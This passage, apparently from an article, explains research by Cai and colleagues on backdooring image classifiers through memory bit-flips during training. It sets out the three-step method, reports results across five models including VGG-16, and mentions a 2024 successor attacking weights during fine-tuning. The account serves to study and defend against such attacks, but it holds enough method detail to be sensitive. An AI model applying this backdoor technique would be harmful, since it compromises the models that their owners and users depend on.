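1. While the victim's model processes training images of the target class, the attacker flips bits in its intermediate results.
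2. Training treats the disturbance as a feature of that class, and the model learns to associate the two.
3. After deployment, the attacker queries the model to find a patch of pixels that produces the target answer.

Across five models, the attack succeeded on an average of 99.98 per cent of triggered images and reduced accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For VGG-16, faults in only a tenth of the training batches were enough. A similar patch for an untampered model worked less than 25 per cent of the time, so the faults caused most of the effect.

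Faults caused during training can have a permanent effect, because the finished weights contain the backdoor, as does every saved copy. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data or know the final weights, but must hit the right intermediate results at the right moments throughout training. Cai and colleagues appear to have modelled these faults rather than caused them in a live training run. Abbasi and colleagues describe a 2024 successor that flips bits in the weights during fine-tuning. Both attacks still need a shared machine with vulnerable memory, which is the hardest requirement of a memory-fault attack. Unlike someone who changes finished weights, the attacker also can't test the exact result in advance.
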